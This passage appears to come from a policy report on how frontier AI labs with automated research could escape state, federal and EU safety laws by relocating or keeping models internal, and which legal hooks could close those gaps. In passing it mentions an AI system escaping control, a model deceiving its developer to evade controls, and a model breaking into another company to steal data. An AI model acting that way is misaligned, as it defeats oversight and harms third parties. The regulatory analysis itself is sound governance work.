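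A threat to move only some of the work is still easier to believe, because the lab could keep its American suppliers and investors. Redwood Research expects even gradual moves to provoke a backlash, but American labs are already expanding in the UAE with the US government's approval. The threat is weaker if officials think the lab is moving work to escape them, because they can refuse the licences the foreign site needs.

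All of these powers belong to the executive, which can decide not to use them. The June order came from an administration that, as Just Security points out, had otherwise boasted of its hands-off approach to AI. If Congress passed an affirmative safety requirement over the objections of a president who wanted faster development, a lab's threat to move its automated research to Abu Dhabi would be quite credible, because the president might gladly let it leave. Congress could reduce that risk by including in the safety law a licence requirement for sending frontier weights abroad, with conditions that the president could not waive.

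## California, New York, Illinois and the EU: what each law attaches to

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, so the laws a lab could try to escape today come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. These laws mostly require labs to publish and report information, so a lab has little reason to move to avoid them. Their wording still matters because a stricter law would probably build on it. Each law depends on a jurisdictional hook, a fact that gives a government a legal basis to apply its rules, such as where a company sells its model or who runs its data centre. A lab that automates its research can change some of these facts quite easily.

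### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it is milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In March 2026 New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act that closely follows the California law (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in May, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in July.

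The three laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws differ more in the connection they require between a developer and the state.

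| Law | Connection to the territory | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None stated | From January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None stated, except for registration | From January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The developer places the model on the EU market | From August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

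Only one of the main state duties, publishing a transparency report, depends on releasing a model. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, except when access is given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A lab that gave a contractor abroad access to a model to help with its research would therefore not have deployed the model.

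The other duties apply whether or not the lab releases the model. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

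The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and must then follow the framework it wrote, so none of this is an affirmative safety requirement. The largest fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeated violation in New York and Illinois. At list prices, five median OpenAI researchers use $3 million worth of AI in a year.

California can apply its law only to companies that its courts can reach, usually those with an office, staff or enough business in the state. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits it to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts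 how far a state can burden trade with other states. But the limit applies to each model separately, so a lab could sell one model in New York and keep a more capable one outside the law by developing and running it elsewhere.

Illinois uses similar wording only for registration. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The remaining duties, including an independent audit, have no territorial limit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the first in any state's law.

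### Does the AI Act cover a lab's own use?

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover internal deployment, which is a lab's use of its own model inside the company before or without releasing it. The Act does not mention such use by name, but *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act's definitions could include it.

The argument begins with AI systems, which are models combined with the software and tools people need to use them. The Act covers companies that put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The definition of an AI system doesn't require the users to be customers, so a lab that let employees in its Paris office use an unreleased system would have put it into service in the EU.

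An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, expect this to cover most models that labs use internally, because a model needs tools and connections to do useful work. No court has tested this reading.

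Two exceptions might still exclude internal use. The first covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. Pistillo reads it as ending when internal deployment begins. The second covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think it should not protect a lab that uses AI to speed up commercial model development. A lab could still claim it for a system built only to do research, and the claim would be stronger if the lab had no plan to sell what the system discovered.

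Pistillo also considers a provision on systems whose output a company uses in the EU. If an AI system doing research in Abu Dhabi wrote code that later ran in a European product, a regulator might argue that the code was the system's output. The Act would then apply very widely, since nearly everything automated research produces could end up in a product. But even if the Act covered the system, it might not impose many duties. The strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, and AI research is not obviously one of them. The EU has also postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act*.

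The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, comes closer to an affirmative safety requirement than the state laws do. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The developer has to make the case for safety, but it also sets the criteria and judges the result. If a regulator applied its own criteria and could refuse approval, this would become the kind of rule that might make a lab want to leave.

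### One lab under four laws

Suppose that in 2028 a lab has 40 staff in California and runs its automated researchers in a Gulf data centre. These researchers are copies of its newest model, which it also sells in New York and Europe. The lab has no office in New York, Illinois or Europe, has revenue above $500 million, and has signed the EU code.

The lab could move all 40 staff to the Gulf and close its California office but keep selling the model. Or it could leave the staff where they are, sell only an older model, and keep the newest for its own research. The table shows how each choice affects the duties that apply to the newest model. "On paper" means the law still covers the lab, but the state would have trouble enforcing it.

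| Duty | Lab as described | Staff move to the Gulf | Newest model used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Holds | On paper | Holds |
| California: transparency report | Holds | On paper | Lapses |
| New York: registration, framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Holds | Holds | Lapses |
| New York: transparency report | Holds | Holds | Lapses |
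| Illinois: registration | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Illinois: framework, audit, internal-use summaries, incident reports | On paper | On paper | On paper |
| Illinois: transparency report | On paper | On paper | Lapses |
| EU: risk assessment and detailed report on the model | Holds | Holds | Probably lapses |

These results are inferences from the texts, and a court might disagree with some of them. New York could argue, for example, that the internal model was only a modified version of the one on sale there. The lab could also bring a duty back by accident. If even one employee ran the newest model in New York, the RAISE Act would probably apply, and if staff used the model in a European office, that would support Pistillo's argument.

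California loses its ability to regulate a lab when the staff leave, while New York and Europe lose theirs when the lab stops selling the model. If the lab moves its staff and stops selling the model that does its research, no law in the table easily applies to that model. New York and Europe would still regulate the older model on sale.

Automation makes both moving a lab and keeping its best model off the market more attractive. Forty people are far easier to move than thousands. Without automation, a lab that kept its best model off the market would give up most of what the model could earn. If the model does the work of thousands of researchers, the lab may gain more from keeping it than from selling access to it.

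The state laws do not stop the lab from copying its model abroad. They require the lab's framework to cover security against unauthorized transfers of unreleased weights, but a transfer the lab chooses to make is authorized. The federal government could still use its export powers to block the transfer.

### Research that is never sold

A government can bar a company from selling in its market. This works well when the product is the danger, but badly when a lab uses a model to design a better one instead of selling it, because there is no sale to block. Harm from the research, such as an AI system escaping control or a thief stealing its weights, could also happen years before a product reached the market.

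Kwon and Casper identify a similar weakness in the scope of existing laws. California and New York require large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A lab could start with a few agents, add more each week and never reach a clear point when the review is due.

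Another concern is how quickly an internal system can change. A lab might assess a model in January, then retrain it on company code and give it new tools throughout February. By March the model could be much more capable, even though no single change counted as material under the lab's own criteria. The state would eventually receive a quarterly summary, but not the underlying test results. The EU code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, but the developer again decides what is material.

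Regulators also know much less about internal systems. Customers, independent researchers and competitors examine a released model whether or not its maker wants them to, but nobody outside the company can examine a model that is only used internally. Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Energy Department could request code, training data and weights from any covered developer, but it would first need to know that the developer existed. The bill would prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a lab could run its automated researchers for years without triggering the prohibition.

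Some of these gaps have narrowed. New York and Illinois will register large developers, though not their internal models. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by a firm with no financial interest in the lab, and the auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Kwon and Casper, writing before the Illinois law passed, found no independent check in any of the laws they studied. The audit covers the lab's duties on internal use, so it could reveal whether a quarterly summary left out something important. But auditors will check whether the lab followed its own framework, not whether its automated research is safe.

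The revenue threshold leaves another gap. In all three states, only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must write a framework and report on internal use. A lab that stopped selling and relied on investors' money would fall below the threshold after a year, unless it belonged to a larger group. It would still have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to assess the risks of its automated research. Such a lab might be rare because compute is so expensive, but it would be unusually dependent on internal research and hard to observe.

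A lab could also use smaller models. According to MultiState, the original RAISE Act covered models distilled from larger ones, but the final version dropped them. If a lab trained a distilled model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it could run millions of copies as researchers without using what the law defines as a frontier model. The larger model would still be covered wherever the law applied to it.

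Regulators can still learn something about the research behind a product by setting conditions on access to their market. Under the EU code, a developer's report on a model must describe how the developer has used that model to develop others. It must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with other AI systems. A stricter law could bar any product whose developer had not shown that its automated research was safe. That would give the regulator influence over the research itself, but the regulator would have to find out what had happened in a data centre abroad, possibly a year or more earlier.

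### Would labs give up a market?

A law that sets conditions on sales works only if labs want to sell in that market. The best evidence on how labs respond to strict markets is GovAI's study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of those releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

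Regulation was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release, although GovAI calls this attribution tentative. Data protection law caused most of the trouble, especially over training on personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection rules, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models.

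These figures suggest that labs value the European market. They released almost nine in ten models there without delay, and delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, they did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. A delay could also be partial. Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans through Anthropic's web app 71 days late, but European software developers could use it from the start.

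A lab might respond differently to a rule that slowed its research, because that would put it behind its rivals everywhere, while delaying a product in Europe loses it only some European sales. If obeying the rule cost more than the market was worth, the lab would stop selling its best models there. The study cannot show how burdensome a rule would have to be for that to happen, because it covers only mild rules and counts a minor model the same as a major one.

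### Four hooks for a stricter law

A government could attach an affirmative safety requirement to the market, the company, the data centre or the chip. The table splits data centres into two categories because a data centre may be outside its operator's home country.

| Hook | Covers research that is never sold? | Holds if the lab runs its research abroad? | Holds if the company relocates? |
|---|---|---|---|
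| Market | Only through conditions on later sales | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data centre's location | Yes | No | Yes, while the work stays there |
| Data centre's operator | Yes | Yes, if the operator comes from the regulating country | Yes, on the same condition |
| Chip | Yes | Yes, for new chips | Yes, for new chips |

The simplest way to regulate automated research is to attach the law to the company. If Congress required every American developer to prove that its automated researchers were safe, an American lab would have to comply whether it ran those researchers in Texas or Abu Dhabi. It could escape only by ceasing to be American, which the federal government could probably prevent. If California passed the same requirement, it could not stop the lab from leaving. The lab could move its 40 staff to Nevada and avoid selling in California, though giving up that market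 would be expensive.

A rule tied to a data centre's location would be easy to enforce, since inspectors could visit the building and the host government could cut off its power. It would also be the easiest rule for an automated lab to escape, if the lab already had chips in another country.

A less familiar option is to regulate the data centre's operator. International law lets a country regulate its own companies abroad, so the United States could require an American firm running a data centre in Malaysia to keep records, check its customers or refuse to serve them. The state laws do not impose such duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. But the federal rule of November 2026 on Chinese customers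 already places a similar duty on data centre operators, for a different purpose.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much computing a law could reach on this basis. They collected public information on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, because they ran many of the largest. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share was 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 5% of all projects by value, though this is probably an underestimate.

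The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the true American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84% of the sample's value. The sample is also uncertain because it relies on disclosures by companies and governments, and China in particular discloses little. It includes projects that developers had planned but not built. Richardson and colleagues also used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, although land, labour and equipment cost more in some countries than in others.

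The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf projects and much of the recent building in Southeast Asia. The American share may have fallen since then if local companies such as G42 and Humain operate most of the new sites, or risen if American cloud companies operate them or G42 becomes American to keep its supply of chips.

The hook could nevertheless be powerful. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the rest, the American government has some legal claim over about three quarters of the total. This estimate combines two different measures, so it is only a rough guide. Few other governments could use the hook. Foreign operators from outside the United States and China ran 12% of the projects in the sample but accounted for a negligible share of the value,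 so a European law aimed at European operators would reach very little computing beyond Europe.

A legal claim over an operator does not guarantee control. The host country might order the operator to ignore American instructions. The result would then depend on each government's power to enforce its claim and on the company's cooperation, according to Richardson and colleagues. Operators also differ in how much they know about their customers' computing. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but a company that supplies only a building, power and cooling may know little more than how much electricity the customer uses.

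Automated research would be harder for operators to recognize than training, because a lab can spread it over many sites. A rule with a computing threshold for each site would miss much of it, so operators in different places would have to combine their records. They would need to learn much more about their customers, who might reasonably object.

A government could also attach the requirement to chips. The United States could allow advanced chips to be sold only to data centres that promise to exclude labs without an approved safety case. A lab could not avoid this condition simply by choosing another country, but the government would lose most of its leverage once the chips were delivered. Richardson and colleagues regard data-centre operators as a useful complement to export controls because operators can also control the chips they already have.

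To work, a chip rule would have to cover universities, banks and hospitals as well as frontier labs, unless officials could tell their uses apart. It would also give buyers another reason to prefer Chinese chips as those chips improved. A rule that applies to operators is more precise, since an operator can refuse one customer and keep serving the rest.

These hooks work better together. Suppose the United States required both American labs and American data centre operators to comply. A lab that relocated could no longer rent from American cloud companies, and one that stayed could not avoid the rule by using a foreign operator. To escape the rule, a lab would have to relocate and find a large supply of chips outside American control. Europe could add a condition on sales, which would still apply to a lab that did both.

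### Labs that ask for stricter rules

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked California for stronger rules, which might suggest that they were not preparing to leave to avoid regulation. But OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it became law, and had earlier warned that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development abroad.

OpenAI changed its position after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which did not trigger California's reporting rules. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked in August for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

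The law already covers some incidents during internal use, but most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or another catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model could break into another company and steal data without meeting any of these conditions. OpenAI's proposal would close this gap, but it would not give California the power to stop the research.

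Anthropic went further in a letter of 15 October to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had set up a working group on strengthening the state's AI laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that Anthropic wanted independent evaluators to report serious risks to the attorney general. Under its proposal, if the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophe, the state could ask a court to halt the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Anthropic also proposed safety auditors inside the labs, paid from a state-run fund, and public risk reports at least every six months.

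OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later. It supported auditors inside the labs and controls for shutting models down, but not court orders to block risky models. The difference matters for relocation because an auditor requires some money and staff time, while a court order could stop a lab's research as its rivals continued.

Critics of the industry often see such requests as attempts at regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. A company might also support a moderate law to prevent a harsher one, or to reassure customers and investors after an embarrassing incident. OpenAI's request fits the last explanation fairly well, since it came within weeks of the break-in and focused on that kind of event.

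The argument about small competitors is weaker here because California's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up would escape most of them unless the state lowered the threshold. Anthropic's proposal would also let a court stop Anthropic's own internal research, which is a lot to give up for a better reputation. The proposal could still benefit Anthropic if the company expected to pass reviews that its rivals would fail. The requests alone don't show which motive matters most, and a company can want a rule both because it is useful and because it hurts competitors.

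They are also limited evidence about whether labs would leave. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for rules they helped design, when moving a whole company was impractical. Neither asked for an affirmative safety requirement, which would make a lab wait until it had shown that its research was safe. Under Anthropic's proposal, a lab could continue its research until the state persuaded a court to stop it.

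A court order of the kind Anthropic suggests could affect automated research outside California. The court would direct the order at the company, so managers in San Francisco would have to switch off AI researchers in Abu Dhabi or face penalties. But a lab with only 40 staff might move them out of the state before the attorney general got to court if it expected such an order. California could make this harder by allowing emergency orders, but once the staff had left, it would depend on the federal government or the state the lab moved to.
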